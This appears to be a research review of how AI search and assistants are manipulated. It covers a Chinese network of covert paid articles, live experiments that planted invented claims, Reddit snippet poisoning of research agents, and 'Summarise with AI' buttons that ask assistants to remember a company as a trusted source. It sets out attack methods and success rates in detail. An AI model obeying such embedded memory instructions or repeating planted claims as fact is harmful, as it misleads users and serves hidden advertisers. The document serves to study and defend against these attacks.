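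This process identified 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and removed 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts with about 733,000 articles. They classified 466,357 of these articles as paid promotion, or "placements".

The figure of 466,357 is a rough estimate. Tang and colleagues ordered two of the articles themselves and inferred that the rest were paid for. Only 11% have an identified client's name in the title. The software labelled half from typical wording in their titles, and most of the rest with a text classifier trained on an LLM's judgments. When a person checked 153 Bilibili articles, their labels matched the software's for 89%, but kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.52.

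The test of the accounts also provides only limited evidence that the rule can tell network accounts from ordinary ones. A person classified 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the signs of coordination. By that person's judgment, 92.3% of the accounts the rule had accepted belonged in the network, and the rule had found 92.3% of those that belonged. But 65 of the 72 accounts belonged, so accepting every account would have been right 90% of the time. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, though the researchers acknowledge that seven is too few to estimate how often it makes this mistake.

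The count could also be too low, because the search missed some accounts. The researchers used the overlap between search results to estimate that they had found 66% of the accounts reachable by client name on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. The count excludes accounts that never put a searched name in a title.

Tang and colleagues describe the accounts as one operation, but several businesses may own them. If a brand hired two agencies, the search for accounts would lead from one agency's accounts to the other's.

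### What the accounts sell

Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, counterfeits and other illegal trade. By contrast, 96% of this network's placements for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services. Consumer goods account for 36%, health products for 17%, financial services for 14%, and beauty and education for 13% each.

Some of these articles can still do harm. One that an AI service cited advised patients to choose a particular brand of liver pills and keep taking them. Another claimed that a supplement's "lung-clearing effect" was 87% ahead of its rivals'. GEO agencies are clients too, and 2,628 placements since 2025 have advertised GEO services.

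The most common format is now the listicle, an article that recommends several products or asks which brand to choose, usually with the client ranked first. Among the Bilibili accounts, excluding those that mostly publish car makers' press releases, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI services were adding web search. Of the listicle titles from 2026, 63% mention a ranking of a specific length and 51% include the year, so they closely match the questions buyers ask.

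Hardly anyone follows these accounts. The median network account on Bilibili has nine followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets the researchers found there. Many network accounts have names that sound like news organisations, and they mix placements with reposted news. One account has three followers and has promoted 44 clients in 915 articles, yet an AI service cited it in an answer about private hospitals. Such accounts would be nearly worthless for ordinary advertising, but an AI service can retrieve their articles even if nobody has read them.

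### Campaigns and the response to exposure

The network promotes its clients in long campaigns. Among lesser-known clients with at least 50 placements, a typical client's longest campaign lasted 196 days. When a Bilibili account posted about a typical client, another account did so in the same week 61.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. The researchers had selected some accounts because they posted at the same time as others, which could have made the comparison circular, but the result held when they excluded accounts selected for that reason alone.

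The accounts also share material. One title, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appears 751 times with small variations on 215 accounts. Tang and colleagues found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that regularly use identical titles. The second account typically publishes its copy 32 minutes after the first.

The largest campaign they describe promoted a bicycle brand. In a little over two years, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements for it. Many of the placements rank bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as the king.

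The CCTV programme had used ranked lists as its main example, and the network later published fewer of them. On Bilibili, titles with a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast.

The bicycle campaign used ranked lists until the end of August, then dropped most of them within days. In early September, 71 of its 80 placements took another form. Some warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" position. The internet regulator had issued a second bulletin on 2 September that again named GEO marketing. The timing is consistent with a response to the bulletin, but the researchers can't tell whether the agency was reacting to it or the client had asked for something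 different. Either way, software that looked only for ranked lists would have missed the new articles, which is one reason Tang and colleagues recommend screening accounts instead.

### How often AI services cite the network

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues asked nine AI services questions of the kind the placements are written to answer, such as which brand of liver pills is good. They used nine such questions, up to three times on each service, and traced the cited pages back to the network. They could retrieve 1,580 different pages and attributed them at three levels, each of which includes the one before:

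- **Strict:** an account in the network wrote the page (4.5%).
- **Extended:** the page's title closely matches a placement for the same client, or its byline names a network account (7.2%).
- **Broad:** the page mentions the client anywhere in its title or text (20%).

The broad level is an upper limit because it includes genuine news and reviews. The strict level misses copies on other websites but also includes a few pages from genuine news outlets. Excluding those pages and some false matches lowers the strict share to 3.9% and the extended share to 5.8%.

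A second test measured how often the answers name a client. It used one question for each of 14 other clients with long-running campaigns. For comparison, the researchers chose a leading competitor for each client that the network doesn't promote. The 334 usable answers from eight services named the client 52% of the time and the competitor 68% of the time.

| AI service | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
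|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | Too few answers | Too few answers |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
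| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Baidu's Wenxin accounts for most of the pages at the strict level. Among the other eight services, the strict share is about 1%. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, so the network reached Wenxin by publishing there. The other services mostly found copies of the articles on other websites.

The paper's conclusion that every service cites the network's articles is too strong for ChatGPT, which cited only pages that mention a client. Those pages may have nothing to do with the network. The researchers also tested ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who use the current apps get newer models and may see different sources.

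DeepSeek had the lowest share at the broad level. A China Advertising Association official told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek ranks sources by type, with government sites and central media at the top and self-published accounts without a news licence at the bottom. This ranking may explain the low share, but it wouldn't stop an agency that pays a licensed news site to publish its article.

### What the percentages cover

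None of these figures is an estimate for AI search as a whole. Tang and colleagues based their questions on the subjects and wording of the placements, and the naming test included only clients with sustained campaigns, so they were looking where they expected to find the network. If nobody had paid for articles about travel kettles, the network's share of the pages cited for a kettle question could be zero. An overall figure would require a random sample of the questions people ask, including those unrelated to shopping.

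The comparison between clients and leaders is also uncertain because it depends on 14 questions. The answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four. With so much variation, the gap between 52% and 68% could be due to chance.

A client's appearance in an answer also doesn't prove that a placement put it there. Some clients have genuine press coverage, and a model may name a brand because it appeared in the training data. In the citation test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it and 15% of the time when none did. The researchers didn't have answers from before the campaigns began, so they can't say how often the services would have named these brands anyway.

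Tang and colleagues did not find that clients that bought more placements appeared more often, either among the 14 clients or in a separate test of 40 clients with very different numbers of placements. A strong and reliable effect should have produced that pattern, so the result undermines the sales claim that more articles bring more recommendations. It doesn't rule out an effect, since the first few articles may produce most of it, or agencies may publish more for brands that are hard to promote.

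The bicycle campaign is stronger evidence of influence because the "one king and four queens" hierarchy is distinctive. Wenxin repeated it in two of three answers about road bikes, and 51 of the 98 references for its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The researchers still can't tell which page the model relied on or who first published the text. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as the king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

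The network was less successful at hiding bad news. When the researchers asked the services whether two of its clients were reliable, 18% of the answers cited a network article defending the client. One client, a stock-advice company, had received a regulatory penalty, and 19 of the 25 answers about it mentioned the penalty. But 21 of 25 answers about which GEO agencies were good named at least one that the network promotes.

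### Similar services outside China

The trade extends beyond China. In January 2026 the *Global Times* described companies from China to Silicon Valley competing for places in AI answers, including ChatGPT's. China Trade News cites a late 2024 Gartner estimate that puts the worldwide market for GEO services at more than $1.2 billion. Neither source shows how much of this business relies on covert articles, and the market figure presumably includes plenty of honest work.

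GEOHunter tested four US services with their location set to Hong Kong or mainland China, using questions about categories that Chinese agencies target. The results show that US services can retrieve the network's articles, but they don't show how often English-language answers rely on similar articles.

Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of conventional search by Bevendorff and colleagues, which examined the top-ranked sites for 7,392 searches for the "best" product of some kind. It classified 16% of the sites as review farms, which publish product reviews in bulk. An AI service that searches the web for the best travel kettle may well retrieve such pages, even if they weren't written for AI.

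### Where honest GEO ends

China Trade News gives the example of a hospital that lists its doctors' names, specialties and consulting hours in a standard format so that AI services can read them correctly. This helps patients as well as the hospital.

Invented rankings, test results and customers are clearly illegitimate. In an October 2026 article for Yicai, a business news outlet, Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, who work on competition law at Nankai University, argue that existing Chinese law covers them. A false ranking can be illegal even if no AI service repeats it. An agency that invents the figures, or knowingly helps a client do so, can be liable alongside the client.

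True but one-sided content is harder to judge. Chen and Zhu say that repeatedly publishing accurate information is not illegal in itself, but that selecting and repeating favourable facts can still mislead a model's users. Ge (2026), in *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制*, proposes four tests: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that all that matters is whether the content is false. Tang and colleagues apply a stricter standard based on the Advertising Law, treating an unlabelled article that promotes a client as covert advertising even if it is entirely accurate.

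The stricter standard makes more sense for AI search because models treat agreement between seemingly independent sources as evidence, as in the SearchGEO experiments. If the Ostrel company publishes its kettle's boiling times under its own name, a model can treat them as the maker's claim. But twenty accounts posing as independent reviewers give the model false evidence that twenty people tested the kettle, even if they publish the same accurate times.

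## Planting a claim in live AI search

The benchmarks described earlier give a planted page directly to the model. In a live test, someone publishes the page on the open web and checks whether AI search finds it and repeats its claim. Journalists and researchers ran several such tests in 2026, and their made-up claims often appeared in at least one service's answers within days. The results depended heavily on where the page was published and how much other people had written about the subject.

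### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact when asked about it, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, or not as quickly, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

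A second page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, also worked. When the interviewer searched for the subject during the conversation, Google's AI Overview (the AI-written answer above the search results) described two officers Germain had made up.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot-dog title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain's best guess is that the first claim had by then gained support from a BBC article and several blog posts. The BBC article said the ranking was false but still repeated it.

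These tests give no success rate because nobody counted how many questions produced the false answer. Gizmodo points out that Google's data show no search interest in the topic, which made it easy to dominate but also means that few people were asking about it.

### A protocol, a keyboard and an opinion

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test on ten services, four from the English-language web and six from China. They first asked each service 120 questions to learn which sites it cites. The 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of a service's citations. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms linked to frequently cited sites. On 15 of them, a newcomer could do both without difficulty.

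In April 2026 they published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. The topics were:

- the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented technique for spacecraft fuel tanks
- an invented ergonomic keyboard
- whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a real debate to which they added an invented report

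Each article contained made-up names and figures, such as a 94.7% reduction in fuel-tank cavitation, that no service had mentioned beforehand. If one of these later appeared in an answer, it had almost certainly come from the articles. The researchers asked every service the same questions each day for a week.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Later answers with a citation | Later answers with a marker |
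|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages overstate how effective the method was, because they count a service's answers only from the day it first cited an article on that topic and exclude services that never cited one. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. If each topic received about a third of the answers, the citation rates were roughly 39% for the protocol, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the programmers.

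Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, stressed that the protocol reached all four English-language tools, while the tools mostly did not pick up the other topics. None of the four cited the keyboard. Only Perplexity cited an article about programmers, and its answers never included a marker.

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited the protocol on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took several days. The researchers deleted every article after the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing the protocol four days later, when the test ended.

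Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten made-up everyday things, including a bookstore, a theme park and a toy, and published only three posts about each. Nine of the ten reached at least one service within a week. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. The tenth, an aroma storage box, failed apparently because the services misread or rewrote its name. DeepSeek cited none of the articles in either round.

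The researchers also hired an agency, which for $14 published 13 posts about an invented research method, and Doubao cited one within an hour.

### Why some websites work and others don't

Germain needed one page on a personal website to plant a claim. Liu and colleagues put 40 articles about a little-known travel destination on a WordPress site they hosted themselves, and no service cited any of them within a week. But a single matching article on a platform that the services often cite did appear. For four other destinations, the article on the often-cited platform also surfaced first every time, and the best result elsewhere took 20 articles.

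Search engines' familiarity with a site probably explains much of this. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 claims for *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* and published one page about each. Some pages went on a domain more than six years old that other sites already linked to. Others went on new GitHub addresses, which the researchers either submitted to Google or left for search engines to discover. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The table gives the share of answers that cited, used or listed the page.

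| Location of the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Germain's site had little traffic, but search engines may well have indexed it already. The WordPress articles might also have done better if search engines had had more than a week to find them.

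The overall success rate of 31% includes seven answers that only listed a planted page as a source. Another 149 answers cited or used a planted page, but 40 of them contained a warning or expressed doubt. The remaining 109, or 22% of all 504 answers, passed on the material without reservation.

The pages appeared almost as often in answers to sceptical questions (28%) as in answers to neutral ones (31%). But when an answer cited or used a page, it was more likely to include a warning if the question was sceptical (41%) than if it was neutral (16%).

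The wording of the page seemed to matter less than its location. Guerra and colleagues included statistics, citations, a summary and other features that GEO research recommends in 46 of the pages, and left them out of the other ten. They found no significant difference between the two groups, although with only ten plain pages they could have missed a modest one. Such features may help a page beat its rivals, but these pages had hardly any rivals.

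### A short comment on a popular page

A seller who doesn't own an established site can post on someone else's. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), from Cornell Tech, examines this route in agents that run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. Of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved, 17% to 23% were user-generated, mostly from Reddit. The same few pages kept coming up. One agent retrieved a single YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

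In the study, the researchers' software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added a sentence of about 13 words to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page. In one case the sentence recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended", alongside real ones. The researchers posted nothing on Reddit, because they considered it unethical to publish false content there. Press coverage still made the study sound like a live attack, and 404 Media reported in its headline that it was "trivially easy" to manipulate AI search through Reddit.

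| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the fake, in those runs | Reports naming the fake, in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's summary reports the middle column, 38% to 51%, but the last column is closer to what an attacker could expect. Even those rates apply only if moderators leave the comment up and the search engine includes it in the snippet. When Zhang and colleagues instead added a longer passage to the end of up to three full Reddit threads per subject, the agents named the fake in 18% to 31% of all runs.

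The agents used GPT-4o mini, an old model. The researchers could not run the attack on commercial products, but they checked which sources those products cite. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's version, so a Reddit comment would probably have much less influence on OpenAI's reports. Reddit is also one of the harder platforms for a newcomer to post on. Liu and colleagues could open an account with just an email address, but some communities require a reputation score before a user may post, and their moderators delete many posts.

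After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements acknowledged attempts to plant claims in AI search and changed their practices. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. An altered page came up for 21.5% of them, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

### Does a lack of other pages explain it?

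A data void is a subject on which little or no reliable material exists. Guerra and colleagues explain that Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for conventional search engines. In a void, a planted page has few competitors for a place in the search results, and the model retrieves little or nothing that contradicts it.

The failures mostly fit this explanation. Notopoulos's hot-dog article came after other pages had named a champion. Much had been written in the debate about programmers' jobs before the planted articles appeared, and they had less effect there than on the other two topics. One of the 56 claims in the Guerra study was about the heavily covered Epstein files, and it succeeded in only one of nine answers.

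The keyboard result is harder to explain, because nobody had written about that product either. But the researchers asked whether it suited a particular use, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it, and the web has many pages about choosing a keyboard. Planting a claim seems to require an obscure question, not just an unknown product name. The ten everyday inventions show a similar pattern. Answers about the three household products (a smart door latch, a toy and the storage box) cited a planted post 15% of the time, compared with 40% for the other seven subjects.

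None of this evidence isolates scarcity as the cause. Liu and colleagues caution that their topics differed in novelty, competition and kind of question at the same time. Guerra and colleagues chose not to compare voids with well-covered subjects, because some voids were already much easier to exploit than others for reasons they could not identify. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) is a benchmark that publishes invented products and has ChatGPT and Gemini rank them. It uses 80 uncommon product categories to limit interference from existing brands, so it can't show how a newcomer would fare in a crowded market.

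A void doesn't guarantee success. The 15 pages that the Guerra team left for search engines to discover were all about invented claims, and none appeared in an answer. A void isn't always necessary, either. The fake restaurant appeared alongside well-known Austin restaurants, and the wristband in the Chinese television programme got into general recommendations. Those fakes only had to appear on a list, though, whereas Germain's page had to supply the whole answer.

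A company in a crowded market can create its own void by inventing a term. Few AI services would recommend the Ostrel kettle because of one new page, since many other pages discuss travel kettles. But if the company prints an invented "Velmar lid rating" on the box, a shopper who asks an AI service what the rating means will probably get an answer based on the company's own page.

The attacker then has to get people to ask about the planted claim. Guerra and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already done this through forum posts or social media, so every question contained the invented term or premise. Adding two more phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions raised the success rate from 31% to 39%.

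### Voids fill up, sometimes with copies

The researcher Osmanovic Thunström posted fake scientific papers about an invented eye condition called bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the listed authors worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and that the text stated the entire paper was made up. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity still described the disease as real, NDTV reports, and researchers in India cited the fake papers in a medical journal. The chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström disclosed the experiment.

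Google's AI Overview also presented "Kyloren syndrome", a fake disease named after a *Star Wars* character in a parody paper, as real. But The Decoder found that Perplexity did not cite the paper and ChatGPT attributed the term to a satirical article.

Publicity seems to have corrected the answers about bixonimania, but it may have strengthened the hot-dog ranking. This could be because more of the new pages about bixonimania made the correction clear, or because the companies intervened. No one has tested either explanation.

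A false claim can also gain support without anybody promoting it. PPC Land describes how chatbots confidently confirmed a Google ranking update that never happened. The search specialist Lily Ray, who also gave Germain the tip for the hot-dog test, thinks that one AI-written article invented the update and other automated sites copied it. Months later, the claim was still online and sites were publishing new articles based on it. By then so many pages discussed the update that the subject no longer looked like a void, although Ray thinks they all repeated the same original mistake.

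### Pro-Russian websites

Researchers who study political claims also disagree about why chatbots sometimes cite Kremlin-linked sites. The best known of these sites belong to the Pravda network, which republishes pro-Russian material in bulk. One explanation is that the network floods the web with so many articles that AI systems can't avoid them. The other is that chatbots cite these sites when a question falls into a data void. Guerra and colleagues report that Alyukov and colleagues reached the second conclusion.

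An audit's choice of questions can largely determine what it finds. Questions about false stories the network invented will tend to fall into voids, because other outlets have had little reason to cover those stories. Questions about major events in the war in Ukraine will return plenty of ordinary reporting. A high rate on the first kind would be compatible with a low rate on the second, and neither would show how often an ordinary user sees the network's material. To separate the two explanations, an audit would have to compare stories with equally little outside coverage but different numbers of network articles.

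The live tests suggest that both volume and scarcity matter. Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on Sohu about each of six invented technologies. The technology with one article received 24 citations in total, and the one with 20 received 128, about five times as many. More articles may therefore help within a void, but with diminishing returns. The comparison is rough because the technology changed along with the number of articles.

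In the Guerra experiment, political subjects were not clearly easier or harder to exploit than business, health or law. The form of the claim mattered more. False details attached to a recent event were the most successful, perhaps because search engines favour new pages. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy, such as one asking why governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas, were the least successful. The researchers suggest that loaded questions may trigger a model's safeguards, though they did not test this.

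## "Summarise with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory

A planted page affects an answer only if AI search retrieves it for that question. Some companies have tried a more lasting method, a "Summarise with AI" button on their websites. Along with the summary request, the button sends the visitor's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 31 companies doing this, but nobody appears to have measured how often assistants saved the instruction or how much it changed their later answers.

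### What an assistant remembers

An LLM retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot therefore store notes about the user outside the model, and their software adds relevant notes to the prompt in later conversations. The notes can cover preferences, current projects and standing instructions, such as "always cite sources".

Users explicitly ask for few of the entries in an assistant's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries in ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. Only 84 (4%) followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "save". An entry the user doesn't recall asking for is therefore normal, so one that came from a company's button would not stand out.

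Memory poisoning means getting a false or unauthorised entry into this store.

### From the button to a later answer

Many assistants accept links that contain a question. Clicking one opens the assistant with the question already in the text box. These links have honest uses, such as letting a news site offer readers a summary of a long article.

Suppose the Ostrel company publishes a guide to removing limescale from kettles, with a summary button under the title:

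1. A visitor clicks the button, expecting a summary.
2. The visitor's assistant opens with the company's text in the box. The text asks for a summary of the guide and also asks the assistant to remember the Ostrel site as a trusted source on kettles.
3. The text goes to the model, either at once or when the visitor presses Enter.
4. The assistant writes the summary and may save the request as a memory.
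5. Weeks later the visitor asks which travel kettle to buy. If the software adds the saved entry to the prompt, the model may favour the Ostrel.

The company doesn't need a page that ranks for the later question. Removing the button also would not remove the memory entry, whereas a deleted page should eventually drop out of search results. But each click affects only one person's assistant, so the method lacks the reach of a planted page, which can affect anyone who asks a matching question.

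The request also reaches the model as the user's own message, so developers can't stop it by telling the model to distrust instructions in retrieved pages.

A saved entry might also influence which pages AI search retrieves. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use remembered details to write search queries, such as a user's diet when they ask for a restaurant. An entry about the Ostrel could likewise add the company's name to a search for kettles, though nobody seems to have tested this.

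### Microsoft's sample

Microsoft's Defender security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported 50 different promotional prompts meant to write to an assistant's memory. It calls this practice AI recommendation poisoning. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing, recipes and business services.

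Most of the published prompts combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the site as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive ones contained a whole paragraph of advertising, including the product's features. The companies behind the prompts were all real businesses, and one sold security products. One prompt promoted a site whose address people could easily confuse with a well-known site's.

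The study shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Microsoft didn't say how many links it examined, so we can't calculate a rate. A sample of email also misses any button whose link nobody has emailed. Microsoft reports that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but the search queries it published for its customers look for these kinds of words. If its researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed prompts worded differently.

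Some coverage overstated the number of companies. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which includes an AI-generated summary, puts it at over 50, apparently the number of prompts.

### Tools for making the buttons

Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools. One is a software package for CiteMET, a marketing method whose name stands for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) introduced the method in June 2025 as a response to falling traffic from Google. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* compares the buttons to social media share buttons and promises to "build your brand into AI memory". The original version of Microsoft's post also named *AI Share Button URL Creator*, a web page that generates the links and likewise promises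 to build a brand's presence in AI memory.

The sellers present this as ordinary marketing. Search Engine Journal objected that the link has no notice that it will try to write to the user's ChatGPT memory. A visitor who clicks "Summarise with AI" has agreed only to a summary, so the objection applies even if the company deserves the trust it asks for.

### Two more cases from Reflectiz

Later in 2026 the security company Reflectiz described two more cases. Reflectiz sells software that monitors websites for such buttons, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it acknowledges in *AI Recommendation Poisoning* that most prefilled links are benign.

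One company that sells software for managing users' consent has summary buttons on its blog for ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Grok. It also uses the buttons to ask the assistant to tag the article as a source of expertise.

The other company sells web security software and has pages comparing itself with competitors. A widget on these pages invites readers to ask an AI instead of taking the company's word for it. The text behind the Grok button tells the assistant to summarise only the company's own page and to save the company's site as a trusted source. Using only that page biases the summary even if the assistant saves nothing.

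Reflectiz considers a leading question about a company's product to be aggressive marketing. It reserves the term "poisoning" for text meant to change the assistant's memory without the user's knowledge. It doesn't say how many sites it checked, and its examples of biased later answers appear to be illustrations rather than recorded output.

### Does one click still send the text?

Microsoft and Reflectiz say the prompts run as soon as someone clicks. This used to be true of ChatGPT. In April 2025 the security company Tenable told OpenAI that a link could prefill a prompt and submit it automatically, including a request to save something to memory. OpenAI rolled out a fix that month, but Tenable found that the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*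 (2025). Yesilyurt had launched CiteMET about two weeks earlier, when one click was probably still enough to run a prompt in ChatGPT.

When publishing a small browser add-on, eeriemyxi (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* that by January 2026 ChatGPT filled in the text box but left the user to send the message. This conflicts with Reflectiz's description, at least for ChatGPT. Other assistants may behave differently, and even products from the same company have not always behaved alike.

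Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link*, for example, says that a link places text in Claude's message box for the user to review and send. But Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* showed that links to the desktop app could submit a prompt without review. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.1.2321. On the Claude website, the user had to press Enter, but Luz (2026) reported in *Claudy Day* that a link could include instructions that were invisible in the box. Anthropic has fixed that too.

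According to its documentation, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code goes further by displaying a warning that the prompt came from an external link and, for prompts over 1,000 characters, an instruction to scroll through the full text before sending.

Having to press Enter gives users a chance to notice the request. Many may still send the text unread, since they have just clicked a button to get a summary. None of these sources measured how many do.

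### Would the assistant save it, and would it matter?

Microsoft demonstrated the process with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. It did not report how often the 50 real prompts were saved this way, saying only that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. The harms in its post, such as a finance chief committing millions to the wrong supplier, are invented.

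The closest test is *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), which used poisoned documents instead of buttons. It paired documents such as news articles and legal filings with false memories about the user, and had assistants process each document. For the main attack, another LLM refined the wording over many attempts. A simpler attack, used for comparison, put the request to save the memory in a fake user review at the end of the document.

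The researchers then opened new conversations without the document to see whether the assistant's software retrieved the false memory and whether the model acted on it. The table covers memories about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour. Its last two columns are for questions related to the false memory.

| Model | Saved, fake review | Saved, refined wording | Retrieved later | Affected the conversation once retrieved |
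|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For an attack to work, every step has to succeed:

P(effect) = P(saved) × P(retrieved once saved) × P(used once retrieved)

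Multiplying the three rates gives about 50% for GPT-5.5 with the refined wording (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) but only 2% with the fake review. For a button, these figures must also be multiplied by the chance that the visitor sends the text.

The topic of the later question mattered even more. When it was unrelated to the false memory, the software retrieved the memory 3% to 8% of the time, and the model then acted on it in at most 6% of cases. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the refined attack succeeded overall 41% to 74% of the time for related questions and at most 1% of the time for unrelated ones. An entry about the Ostrel would therefore probably affect answers to questions about kettles, which are the only answers the company needs to influence, and almost never affect others.

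These figures don't apply directly to the buttons. An assistant might save a button's request more readily, because it appears to come from the user. But a note that a company is a trusted source is vaguer than a false preference for a brand, so it might have less effect on a recommendation. The companies also wrote their prompts in plain language and may never have tested them.

The researchers repeated some attacks by hand on the assistants' real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The researchers had chosen these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable, but the figures aren't typical success rates.

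Two other studies looked at how stored memories affect later answers. In *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), an AI agent summarised Reddit comments, stored the summary and later answered a question on the same topic. Its answers were biased in 45.0% of cases with an empty memory, 55.0% with a summary of all the comments and 73.3% with a summary of only the biased ones. One-sided notes can evidently sway an answer even when they contain no command, although the model was often biased to begin with.

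*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poisoning had less effect on every memory system it tested when the memory already contained many ordinary conversations, because more entries competed for retrieval. A click on one of these buttons might therefore affect someone who has used an assistant for years less than it affects a new user.

### Changes to memory

Developers can instruct a model not to save memories based on requests in outside documents. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best of these instructions cut the save rate to between 0% and 6.2% for memories about preferences and behaviour. But when the attacker could adapt the wording to the defence, the rate on Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

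This defence also leaves a gap for buttons, because a prefilled prompt looks like a direct request from the user. When the researchers tested models with the instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to. To close the gap, the assistant's software would have to record that the text came from a link and treat it differently.

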